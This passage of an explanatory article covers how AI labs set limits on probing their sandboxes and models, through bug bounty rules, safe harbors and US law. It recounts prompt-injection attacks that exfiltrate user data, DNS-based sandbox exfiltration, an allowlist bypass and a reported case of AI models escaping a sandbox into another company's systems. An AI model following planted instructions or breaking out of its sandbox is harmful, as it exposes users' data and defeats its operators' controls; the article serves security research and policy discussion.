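# How AI labs tell users which probing of sandboxes, tools and models is allowed

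## What are users probing, and why do they need to be told the limits?

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, offer them to the public through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Besides conversing, these products write and run programs, open files, fetch web pages and work inside a user's other accounts. Some users probe them, which means exploring or testing them beyond ordinary use to learn how they work or where they fail. They may do this out of curiosity, to get more out of the product or to find its faults. Labs invite some probing and forbid some, and they set out the limits in several documents meant for different readers.

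In *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, the security researcher Marco Figueroa (2024) describes trying to look at the computer on which ChatGPT runs code. He expected ChatGPT to respond to "ls /", the Linux command for listing top-level directories, with a definition of the command, so he typed "list files /" instead. ChatGPT listed the directories. Users can't tell from directory names alone whether they have used a feature, found a fault or gone somewhere forbidden. That depends on which part of the product the names came from, and a deployed AI product has many parts.

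### The layers of a deployed product

The model is the trained network that turns text into more text. It cannot list files by itself. The lab surrounds it with software, and the model's environment is everything in that software that a user can reach through the model.

That environment usually includes written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, either from the lab or from whoever built the product on top of the model. Users do not see these instructions but can often get them easily. Figueroa found that custom versions of ChatGPT, which users configure and share, would reveal their makers' instructions on request and even package the makers' reference files for download.

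A tool is a function that the model calls by writing a request in a set format. The product's software carries out the request and returns the result. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Code execution tool*, turning on code execution gives Claude two tools. One runs commands in Bash, the usual command language of Linux, and the other views, creates and edits files.

The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer built so that code inside it cannot reach other systems or customers. Anthropic describes its own as a Linux container with 5 GiB of memory, one processor and file access limited to a workspace directory. Its manual for developers uses a file listing as the example of a Bash result, the same kind of output that surprised Figueroa in another lab's product.

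Sandboxes differ in whether they can reach the network. Anthropic disables internet access in its container completely. Developers who use OpenAI's *Containers* can choose between no access and a list of approved domains. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in January that ChatGPT's own sandbox could not make ordinary outbound requests but could install software packages through a relay run by OpenAI. By late July he was reporting that anyone who switched the ChatGPT mobile app from "Chat" to "Work" mode got a container with internet access. The limit thus differs between two modes of one app, and the rule a user learned in January would have been out of date by late July.

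A sandbox runs on a host machine, and the same infrastructure serves other customers, whose containers and files should be invisible to the user. Anthropic promises full isolation from both the host and other customers. With coding assistants, however, the host may be the user's own computer. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, restricts only Bash commands. Anthropic warns that the file tools and any connected servers still run directly on the host.

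The outermost layer consists of other companies' services, such as mail, calendars and file stores. Users connect their assistants to these, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both leave these services under their owners' terms, so a user with four connectors has four more sets of rules to follow.

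### Looking around, crossing a boundary, testing behaviour

Figueroa's request was a case of looking around, which means exploring a product with the access it gives users. Asking a model to describe its tools and printing the sandbox's settings are other examples. No safeguard prevents this, and the user gets only what the product would give anyone who asked.

Trying to cross an isolation boundary is a different activity, even when the commands look similar, because the user is trying to reach something the system is designed to block, such as the host's files, another customer's container or a restricted network address. If the attempt succeeds, a security control has failed, as can happen in any other software, and people who had no part in the test can be harmed.

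Users can test a model's behaviour by trying inputs to see what it does, which need not involve a boundary between computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or file to make a model that reads it act against its user's wishes. These failures are intermittent, unlike most ordinary software flaws. When OpenAI (2026) opened a reward programme for safety flaws, it asked that any attack hijacking a user's assistant work at least half the time.

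A curious person can drift from reading about a feature into testing a security control without noticing. Willison went from one to the other within a few prompts. He had learned of a ChatGPT tool that downloads files from the web, and he wondered whether an attacker could use it to smuggle out private data inside a web address. He asked ChatGPT to build such an address, and the tool rejected it with an error. He then got a short string through a different tool, but a filter stopped a longer one. He concluded that the design looked safe and said he would like to see a professional try harder.

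The layer a command reaches matters more than the command itself. Suppose a user has an assistant list files in the user's own sandbox. *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, 2024) quotes OpenAI's rule that running code there is intended. If the same command returns files from the host or another customer, the isolation has failed and the user has found a reportable flaw, even if they weren't looking for one. Anthropic's rules for outside researchers require them to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, keep no data, and report any data they reached by accident. A user who opens the other customer's files and saves a few would violate those rules.

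Users can also probe the services connected to a model. Listing one's own folders on a company's shared drive is ordinary use, but searching through the connector for folders it should hide is a test of the drive provider's system, and an AI lab cannot give permission for that. OpenAI's safety programme requires testing of MCP risks to comply with the third party's terms.

### Which document is for whom

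Labs state their limits in documents of several kinds, and few users have reason to read more than one or two of them.

| Document | Intended readers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Every account holder | The contract, including when the lab may close an account |
| Usage policy | Everyone who sends input to the models | Allowed and forbidden uses |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Outsiders who look for flaws or come across them | How to test and where to report, with or without payment |
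| Bug bounty rules | Outsiders who hope for payment | Which reports the owner wants and what it pays |
| Safe-harbor clause | Researchers who follow the owner's rules | The owner's promise not to take legal action |
| Technical documentation | Developers | What the product does and what it isolates |

Bug bounty rules centre on scope, meaning the systems, kinds of flaw and methods that a programme covers. All the documents are based on authorization, the owner's permission to access or test a system. Much computer-crime law depends on whether someone had that permission.

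The documents with the most readers contain the broadest prohibitions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* forbid users to try to discover the "underlying components" of its services or to bypass any protective measures. Read literally, that could cover Figueroa's file listing, which OpenAI's bounty rules treat as a product feature. Someone who only uses ChatGPT has agreed to the terms but has no particular reason to read the bounty rules.

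Usage policies vary in how much they explain. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers people who use Claude through another company's product. It bars them from jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization", and it exempts research within an authorized bounty or disclosure programme from its separate ban on breaking into computer systems. It also tells users that running into a block is not in itself a violation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists "unsolicited safety testing" among forbidden uses, without explaining whether this means testing OpenAI's models without an invitation or using those models to test someone else's system.

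### Allowed, in scope, rewarded, protected

Much of the confusion comes from treating four properties of an act as one, when none of them guarantees the others. An act is allowed if no rule that binds the user forbids it. It is in scope if the owner of a programme has asked for reports of that kind. It is rewarded if the owner pays for it, and protected if the owner has promised not to take legal action over it.

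A lab can allow users to list files in their own sandbox without treating this as in scope or rewarding it, since there is no flaw to report. A valid report can also be in scope and earn nothing. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a given flaw, so a researcher who reports it a day later gets no money for the same work.

The phrase "out of scope" causes the most trouble, because readers can't tell from it alone whether something is forbidden or just unpaid. In Anthropic's bounty rules, as they stood in May 2026, it heads a list of findings that the company doesn't reward. For a missing security flag on a cookie, the phrase means little more than that Anthropic won't pay for the report. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, are on the same list, but Anthropic forbids them outright a few paragraphs later. Jailbreaks are also on the list, yet the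 company gives an email address and asks people who encounter them to write in. That invitation doesn't quite permit people to go looking for jailbreaks, and deliberate jailbreaking still needs prior authorization under the *Usage Policy*.

A lab can also reward reports of a problem while prohibiting some ways of finding it. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, but the company's usage policies forbid users from trying to extract protected reasoning by circumventing safeguards. Someone who finds such a leak by accident seems to be within the rules. The position is less clear for someone who sets out to cause one in order to report it.

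A safe harbor gives researchers limited protection. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, defines it as an organization's statement that it authorizes good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix flaws in a manner designed to avoid harm, and will not take legal action over it. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. A promise not to suspend a researcher's account is called a technical safe harbor, and a lab can give either kind without the other. A lab also cannot make promises on behalf of others. *Safe Harbor*, a free template that organizations can copy into their policies, includes a waiver of any terms of service that would interfere with security research and a warning that the policy does not bind independent third parties.

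### What the lab knows and the user does not

Users typically learn where a lab's boundaries are by running into them, whereas the engineers who built them already know. When Willison noticed ChatGPT's new abilities in January 2026, he could find no documentation of them. He suspected at first that he was using an unreleased preview, so he repeated his experiments on a free account to check. In November 2024 he had already judged OpenAI's bounty rules a better description of the sandbox than its official documentation. Users who look for the rules may have to read several pages to find them. OpenAI's help page *How to Report Security Vulnerabilities to OpenAI* refers would-be testers to the company's disclosure policy to learn what is in scope, and the short disclosure page refers them to the bounty programme for the detailed rules.

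When a lab doesn't say which probing is allowed, it hurts itself as well as its users. Cautious users avoid harmless features and don't report odd results. Bolder users assume that whatever works is permitted, and may go on to probe parts of the system where other people's data is at risk.

Forbidding nearly everything doesn't help users, because if the same words cover both listing a directory and attacking the host, users can't tell which of the two the lab minds. It may also discourage research. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that broad readings of terms against "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection deter people from looking for flaws, and that researchers are unsure what to report, when and to whom. They write that many report nothing, or tell one developer about a flaw that affects several. The size of the loss is uncertain,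 because the paper is a call for reform and unreported flaws are hard to count. HackerOne (2026) also cited the risk that legal ambiguity can slow responsible research as its reason for launching a standard safe harbor for AI testing, though it has a commercial interest in more testing.

Labs have reasons to be vague. Describing their defences in detail would help attackers, and a broad promise to protect researchers might also protect people who only claim to be researchers. Publishing the basic facts, at least, seems to help attackers less than labs might fear. Anthropic already publishes that its container has no internet access and isolates each customer from the others, which tells users what the limits are without telling anyone how to get past them. The risk of protecting impostors is harder to dismiss, and it explains why safe harbors come with so many conditions.

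The usual advice to anyone in doubt is to ask first. HackerOne tells researchers to clarify borderline conduct before engaging in it, and under the *Safe Harbor* template, they submit a report before going further. This is sensible for professionals who have read the policy and can tell when they are nearing a limit, but someone who has typed "list files /" out of curiosity may not know there is a limit to ask about.

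## Where do labs draw the edge of the sandbox?

OpenAI's bug bounty rules set a limit for people who explore ChatGPT's sandbox, but Figueroa found it only after he had finished exploring. The passage, which Willison quoted in November 2024, classed running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox as out of scope because it was "an intended product feature". OpenAI wanted reports of code running outside the sandbox.

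### OpenAI's markers

Someone typing commands to a remote machine can't see where they run, so OpenAI described how to recognize the inside of the sandbox. Anyone who claimed to have escaped had to include the output of a standard Linux command that prints the version of the kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's sample output from inside the sandbox showed a kernel dated January 2016. OpenAI also said that the current user would be named "sandbox" and that the list of running processes would show no other user. A 2016 kernel would be unusual on a live cloud server in 2024, which is presumably why it could help identify the sandbox.

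Testers could check all this with three harmless commands, and OpenAI's staff would have fewer mistaken reports to read. OpenAI had to describe the sandbox's normal state to exclude it from its rewards, so the passage also served as documentation, which the company hadn't planned. This is why Willison preferred the rules to the official documentation. He noticed that they also filled in missing details about several other parts of the platform.

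The description would have helped Figueroa in May 2024, when ChatGPT returned an error about a missing directory while helping him tidy up some code. He wondered whose computer the directory was missing from. He listed the system's folders, spent hours on one that held OpenAI's internal files, and uploaded, ran and moved his own scripts. Once he thought he had enough for a report, he went to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosted OpenAI's bug bounty programme. He saw a possible payout of $20,000, then read further and learned that his finding was out of scope. He had done nothing wrong under the bounty rules, but he couldn't have known that while he was exploring.

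Figueroa then concluded that running commands and extracting the instructions of custom ChatGPT versions were "all fair game" as long as nobody left the container. The passage of OpenAI's rule that Willison quoted covers only running code, not extracting instructions. Figueroa may well be right about what OpenAI tolerates, but he inferred that an activity is allowed from OpenAI's statement that it doesn't want reports of it.

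One of Figueroa's observations doesn't fit the rule. When a user shared a conversation, someone with a different account could open the files stored in it. Both people would have seen the 2016 kernel and the user name "sandbox", so by OpenAI's markers neither had left the sandbox. Those markers can't be used to tell whether this is a convenience or a leak, because that depends on whether the person who shared the conversation expected the files to go with it.

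### What changed in November 2026

The markers describe the sandbox as it was in 2024. By January 2026, a rule about a "Python code interpreter" no longer covered everything Willison could do there. Routine maintenance can also make the markers outdated. If OpenAI replaced the kernel and forgot to edit the rules, an honest tester who had never left the sandbox would see an unfamiliar kernel version and mistakenly report an escape.

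*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its programme's rewards in November 2026, but reports no change to what counts as a flaw. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can still earn $100,000, and bonuses can take the total to $172,000. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports, gives regular contributors larger bonuses through a five-tier loyalty scheme, and plans short campaigns with their own bonus pools for people who test new features. The incentive to look for the edge of the sandbox has grown considerably since Figueroa's $20,000, but the announced changes don't make that edge easier to find.

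OpenAI's other policies give a more general definition. Its policy on CVEs, the public identifiers for known security flaws, covers technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of OpenAI's systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). Because this definition doesn't mention a kernel version, it will still apply if the kernel changes. It also gives the same result as the 2024 rule in easy cases, such as Figueroa's file listing.

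In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate programme for safety flaws, which accepts problems that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". OpenAI directs reports of anything that gives users access "beyond authorized permissions" to its security programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. This helps a researcher decide where to file a report, but not a user who is unsure whether a newly discovered folder is within their permissions, because it assumes they already know what those permissions are.

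### Claude Code and the user's responsibility

A boundary is harder to set when the software runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic owns no barrier around much of what Claude Code does to a user's files, so it sets the boundary partly by what the user has agreed to.

In its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic describes auto-accept-edits, a mode in which Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking each time. Anthropic acknowledges that other software on the machine may sometimes execute those files. For example, a developer's tools might run a script from the folder at every build. If Claude edits that script, its permission to edit files also lets it run code. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability and holds the user who enabled the mode responsible.

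The note helps researchers avoid working on reports that Anthropic will reject. It's less clear that the note reaches the users it makes responsible. Someone who switches on the mode to avoid repeated approval prompts has agreed to edits, but may not realize that those edits can lead to execution. Anthropic explains this in a document for bug hunters, much as OpenAI did with its sandbox.

By contrast, Anthropic counts it as a flaw if a command gets past Claude Code's permission prompt, which asks for the user's approval before a command runs. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a broad fix for such bypasses. It still welcomed reports, but warned that it would probably close as duplicates any that the fix would cover.

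Something similar happened with Claude Code's list of approved network destinations. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher named Guan found that the filter and the operating system could parse the same address differently, so that a forbidden destination looked like an approved one. The flaw was in the product from 20 October 2025 until Anthropic fixed it in an April 2026 update. Anthropic marked Guan's report as a duplicate. The fix suggests that Anthropic regards the list as a real boundary.

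These decisions make sense if the test is whether the product did something the user hadn't agreed to. Users who turn on auto-accept have agreed to edits in advance, while those who leave the prompt on expect Claude Code to ask them. Users who write a list of destinations expect Claude Code to enforce it. But the test depends on users understanding what they have agreed to, and that gets harder as the settings grant more. Claude Code's Auto Mode, for example, lets the model decide which tools to use. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, got Claude Code to follow planted instructions by asking it to summarize a web page. He argues that the real boundary is operating system isolation and control over outgoing network traffic, and that nobody should trust the model's output. Anthropic had not responded publicly when the report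 came out.

Anthropic also pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to add a security risk to its documentation, so a missing warning can be worth reporting even when the code works as designed. For the first month after release, Anthropic treats flaws in beta products and research previews as "non-core", whereas OpenAI plans to pay extra to people who test what it has just launched. Outsiders are also likely to know least about how a feature should behave during that first month.

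### Vercel puts a price on results

Vercel, a web-hosting company, rents sandboxes to developers whose AI agents need somewhere to run code. It invited researchers to break the sandboxes, offering up to $50,000 per report from a $1 million pool (Vercel, 2026). The offer was open for two weeks from 18 August 2026, or until the money ran out. The top reward was for a flaw that would let an attacker read or modify another customer's data.

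Vercel runs a customer's code in a Linux container inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It counts only the microVM as a security boundary and describes the container's walls as a convenience for developers. It assumes that the code inside is "fully hostile" and has full control of both the container and the kernel beneath it. Vercel therefore doesn't want reports from researchers who break out of the container but not the microVM.

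This assumption removes most of the uncertainty that Figueroa faced. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards try to escape the sandbox. The model mapped the kernel, built its own virtual machine to reproduce its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input to make it fail. That behaviour might look alarming in a consumer chatbot, but it would have earned nothing under Vercel's rules because the model never got past the boundary.

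Vercel also drew a boundary around the network, because code can do harm without leaving its virtual machine. A break would include reaching an internet address that the customer hadn't authorized, smuggling data out, or obtaining passwords and keys that Vercel's firewall holds outside the sandbox. The firewall runs on the host, where code in the sandbox can't switch it off. Vercel based rewards on the greatest impact a researcher could demonstrate, starting at $1,000 for low-severity flaws. It wanted to "see the boundary break", so it refused to pay for findings based only on reading the code.

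Requiring a live demonstration keeps out speculative reports, but it also requires researchers to cause the breach that the boundary exists to prevent. When the target is another customer, they can limit the risk by opening a second account and attacking that. The risk is harder to limit when the target is the host machine, which other customers may be sharing. A company can manage this during a two-week contest that it has prepared for, but it would be reckless for a lab to require live demonstrations from everyone who uses a chatbot.

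### Findings that vendors rejected and then accepted

The wording of a boundary matters most when someone reports a flaw that the lab didn't foresee when writing it. Rehberger reported such a flaw in Claude in October 2025 and describes it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic had recently let the sandbox in Claude's app reach a short list of internet addresses, mainly so that Claude could install software packages. The list included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads. Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude collect a user's private data and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.

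Rehberger reported this on 25 October. The ticket was closed an hour later, with a reply that the issue was explicitly out of scope because it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries. By 30 October Anthropic had confirmed that such data theft was in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake, which it blamed on a problem in its process.

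The wording makes the mistake easy to understand. Anthropic's May 2026 policy excludes "issues related to model content and responses", with jailbreaks among the examples. Rehberger's attack begins with a model responding badly to some text, so someone who sorts reports by how an attack starts will group it with jailbreaks, even though the victim suffers a data breach. The policy mentions neither prompt injection nor data theft through the model, so a new member of staff could make the same mistake.

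Anthropic's documentation had already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Such a warning can make a flaw look like a known property of the product. Rehberger objected that users might reasonably assume the default setting, which Anthropic had named after package managers, was safe. Anthropic accepted the report, but the general route was left open. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a similar theft in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that organizes files on a user's computer, again through the approved connection to Anthropic's own interface. PromptArmor said it published because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and left it to users to keep sensitive files away from the product.

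Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took much longer to change its mind. It sells a code sandbox for AI agents and advertised one of its network modes as providing "complete isolation". The security company BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still look up internet names, and that an attacker could use the lookups to carry messages in and out (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries*, 2026). BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025, and the researcher received a $100 gift card. According to an account reposted on longform.social, AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it within days, and in December declared the behaviour "intended functionality".

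Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that AWS then rewrote its documentation, without issuing a patch, to explain that the mode allows limited outside access, including name lookups. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. By 22 April it had added that AWS had taken further steps and that data could no longer leave by this route.

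The two companies seem to have agreed on what the code could do but disagreed about whether it broke a promise. The documentation had promised "complete isolation", and the product didn't provide it. Correcting the documentation was better than leaving the claim in place, but it made customers who had chosen the mode for its isolation no safer. The correction also moved the boundary after a researcher had crossed it, so what was a flaw under the September wording had become a feature by December. AWS eventually closed the route, which suggests that by "intended" it had meant something closer to "hard to change".

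A third case is less well documented. Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems, examined Google's coding program Antigravity within a day of its launch. It found that a malicious project folder could leave behind code that ran every time the program started, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it. Antigravity required users to mark a folder as trusted before working in it. Agentpedia's *Antigravity security guide*, a secondary source, reports that Google closed the finding on 21 November 2025 as intended behaviour and reopened it after Mindgard went public. If that is right, Google first reasoned that a user who trusts a folder accepts what its contents do. But people who trust one folder haven't agreed to let it affect all their other projects, and they couldn't use the program without trusting at least one folder.

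### Location, marker or effect

Vendors have tried to define the edge of the sandbox by where code runs, by what a tester sees on the screen, and by what happens to other people's data and systems. These definitions give the same result for Figueroa's file listing but differ on other cases.

| Case | Did code leave its container? | Would markers like OpenAI's reveal it? | Could it harm someone outside the test? |
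|---|---|---|---|
| Figueroa lists files in ChatGPT's sandbox | No | No | No |
| Rehberger's document sends a user's data to another account | No | No | Yes |
| BeyondTrust gets messages out of AWS's sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| A tester leaves Vercel's container but stays in the microVM | Yes | Probably | No |

The edge is easiest to explain when it is defined by location. A person with no security training can follow "You may run what you like in your own container" and know what is allowed before typing anything. But Rehberger and BeyondTrust both got data out of a sandbox through openings the vendor had left, without breaking through a boundary. The owner also has to specify which boundary counts, as Vercel did, and the definition helps little when an assistant works directly on the user's own files.

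Testers can check a marker in seconds without touching anyone else's data. Markers suit the narrow question that OpenAI asked in 2024, which was whether a supposed escape had happened. But they go out of date, and they have a weakness specific to chatbots, because a language model can print convincing command output without having run the command. A surprising kernel version in a conversation is weak evidence until the tester has confirmed that the command ran. Ordinary users would also have to know about the markers in advance, and few readers of a chatbot's help pages are likely to.

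Defining the edge by effect comes closest to what owners care about, and it would have put Rehberger's report in the right category on the first day. The drawback is that testers may have to take an action to learn its effect. The owner also has to list the effects in enough detail to prevent disputes like the one between BeyondTrust and AWS. Vercel's list of network breaks does this well, though it is written for professionals.

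Owners can tell people what they may do by specifying where they may do it, and what to look out for by describing the effects. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* does this in its rule on Dependabot, a service that updates the outside software a project relies on. GitHub explains that the update jobs are meant to execute arbitrary code, so doing so isn't a flaw, and that their sandbox is there to keep the code away from private network resources and other users' data. The rule is a few lines long and contains no version numbers, so it should stay accurate as long as the sandbox's purpose doesn't change.

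## When does the law treat probing as unauthorized?

Labs can say where they think a sandbox ends, but courts decide whether going past that point breaks the law. In the United States, a user who probes an AI product may have to consider a hacking statute, a copyright statute and the contract they accepted when they signed up. Each depends on different facts, and breaking the contract doesn't automatically violate the hacking statute. In the hardest case, which is peculiar to AI, a user gets a model to do or reveal something its maker tried to prevent, using only a prompt that the product accepted.

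### Gates that are up or down

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Its central provision forbids getting information from a computer by deliberately entering it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has been given. It covers almost every computer connected to the internet, including those that run chatbots. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue.

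Someone who enters a company's server with a stolen password has no authorization at all. Exceeding authorized access is harder to identify because the person already has permission to use the computer. The statute defines it as using that permission to obtain or alter information that the person isn't entitled to obtain or alter. Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a rule on how to use the computer was enough to exceed authorized access. Under the broader reading, ignoring a website's terms of service could be a federal crime.

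The Supreme Court settled part of the question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database to sell information. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court reversed his conviction, describing access as a gate that is either up or down. Under its ruling, people exceed their authorized access only if they get information from an area of the computer that is closed to them, such as a file, folder or database. Using an area that is open to them with a bad motive doesn't count.

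In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can put an area off limits or whether a contract or policy can too. A rule about use, such as "don't search this database for private gain", can't turn permitted access into a crime, but a rule about access, such as "don't open this folder", still might make that access criminal. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Lemley and Henderson argue that after *Van Buren* nobody can bring a CFAA claim based only on a breach of a public website's terms. That seems right for rules about use, but the footnote leaves open whether breaching terms that close off part of a system could support a claim. OpenAI's ban on trying to discover the "underlying components" of its services could be read as a rule about use or about access.

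### Can a prompt go through a gate?

Legal writers often use "prompt injection" for both a user's own jailbreak ("direct" injection) and text planted for someone else's assistant to read ("indirect" injection). Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examine both in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024).

People who get past a login without permission are in the weakest legal position. Anything they then obtain by prompting is unauthorized, and good intentions are no defence. The law is less clear for account holders, who are allowed to log in. Whether they exceed their access depends on whether the model, its hidden instructions and its training data count as separate "areas" from the box where they type.

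*Van Buren* can be read two ways on whether coaxing a model into revealing its hidden instructions exceeds authorized access. In some passages, the Court describes exceeding access as entering a closed part of the computer, and a user who types a prompt never goes past the input box. Albert and colleagues compare this user to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Elsewhere, the Court refers to obtaining information located in off-limits areas, which doesn't require entering them. Under that wording, coaxing out the instructions could be enough, and even a simple safety filter might make the instructions off limits. Albert and colleagues conclude that an account holder's liability is plausible but not certain.

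Kilovaty (2024) takes the broader view in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*. He argues that a model's content restrictions are code that separates what users may get from what they may not, so deliberately bypassing them is access without authorization. He compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field and gets back records that the database should protect. In his view, it makes little difference whether the information was already stored or the model generated it.

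Lemley and Henderson think it's a stretch to call it hacking when a user gets around a model's refusal by rewording the request. They describe a model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool but agrees when the user asks for one as a classroom example. The user has asked a question that the model will answer, even though its maker would prefer it didn't. The user hasn't stolen a password or broken any access code.

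The legal scholar Orin Kerr has suggested that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". Kilovaty concedes that he isn't sure how to apply this distinction to AI, which is a difficulty for his own argument. The safeguards of 2023 look more like speed bumps. In one study from that period, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. But if Kerr's distinction is right, better safeguards would strengthen the case for prosecuting people who get past them, including researchers whose work helped improve them.

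The narrow reading seems more convincing when a model writes something new, because no stored information was behind a gate. The SQL comparison is stronger when a prompt makes a tool fetch something that already exists. In a code sandbox, the "files, folders, or databases" of *Van Buren* are real ones, and a command that opens a folder enters it about as literally as software allows, whether the user typed the command or asked the model to run it.

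This doesn't put Figueroa in much danger. He listed and read files in his own container. No technical barrier prevented this, and OpenAI's bounty rules called running code there an intended feature, so it would be hard to argue that the gate was down. A user whose command returned another customer's files would be at much greater risk, because any sensible reading puts those files off limits, and the fact that the product accepted the prompt would show only that the barrier had failed.

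Intent could still protect someone who reached those files by accident. Courts ask whether the access was the person's conscious objective, so seeing an unexpected directory listing should be a weak basis for a charge. Opening the files one by one after realizing whose they are would be much harder to explain as an accident.

Indirect injection fits the statute badly for a different reason. The person who plants the text never touches the victim's account, and the victim's assistant uses access it legitimately has. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, such an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access. Albert and colleagues see the same problem, since the user triggers the attack unintentionally and the attacker doesn't perform the access.

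### Damage, and returning after a ban

One of the CFAA's damage provisions forbids knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer. It can apply to users with valid accounts, because it doesn't depend on whether they were authorized to access the system. But the statute defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and courts have generally held that merely disclosing information doesn't qualify. Extracting a chatbot's instructions is therefore unlikely to count as damage, but deliberately crashing the service could.

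In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court let a company sue a union under this provision over an email campaign that disrupted the company's network. The court rejected claims under two related provisions, which require access without authorization, because the company hadn't shown that the union lacked permission to email it. By the same reasoning, account holders are less exposed to those two provisions than people who break in.

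A company that sues over lost money generally has to show a loss of at least $5,000. Under the statute, the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing the harm counts toward this amount, so a lab that assigned several engineers to an incident could reach it quickly. *Van Buren* may help defendants, since the Court indicated that the loss must come from technological harm.

The law is less clear when an AI agent does the probing. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The firm argues that a company could be liable for recklessly causing damage if it deliberately disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. But the provision it cites also requires intentional access without authorization, and recklessness is enough only for the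 damage. A court would have to decide whether a company intended a break-in that its model devised. The same question could arise for a user who tells an agent to test a sandbox and then leaves the agent unattended.

Continuing to use a lab's product becomes legally riskier once the lab has withdrawn permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban might likewise be acting without authorization, even if the new password works.

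### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to improve the safety or security of the type of device or service they accessed, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

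The word "solely" could exclude people who are just curious. Figueroa wasn't looking for a security flaw when he first listed ChatGPT's files, so the definition arguably didn't cover him until he started preparing a report. He would probably benefit more from another part of the policy, which tells prosecutors not to charge someone merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, so it can't stop a lab from suing, and the department could withdraw it without Congress. State prosecutors enforce their own hacking laws, and California's closely resembles the CFAA. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

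Labs don't always use "hacking" in its legal sense. In February 2024, OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms. OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the newspaper's copyright lawsuit, not in a CFAA claim, so it gives little idea of how a court would rule. It does suggest why researchers worry about how a company might describe their prompts in a dispute.

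### Copyright law and the locks on a model

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Breaking the encryption on a film disc is a typical violation. AI products contain software that is probably copyrighted, so some researchers feared that bypassing a model's safeguards might also violate section 1201.

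Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne and other supporters asked the Office to extend it to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would cover disc players containing AI.

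In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended against the exemption. She agreed that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but found that section 1201 wasn't what prevented it. The researchers were working on services controlled by companies that could close their accounts with or without an exemption.

She also doubted that researchers were circumventing anything in the legal sense:

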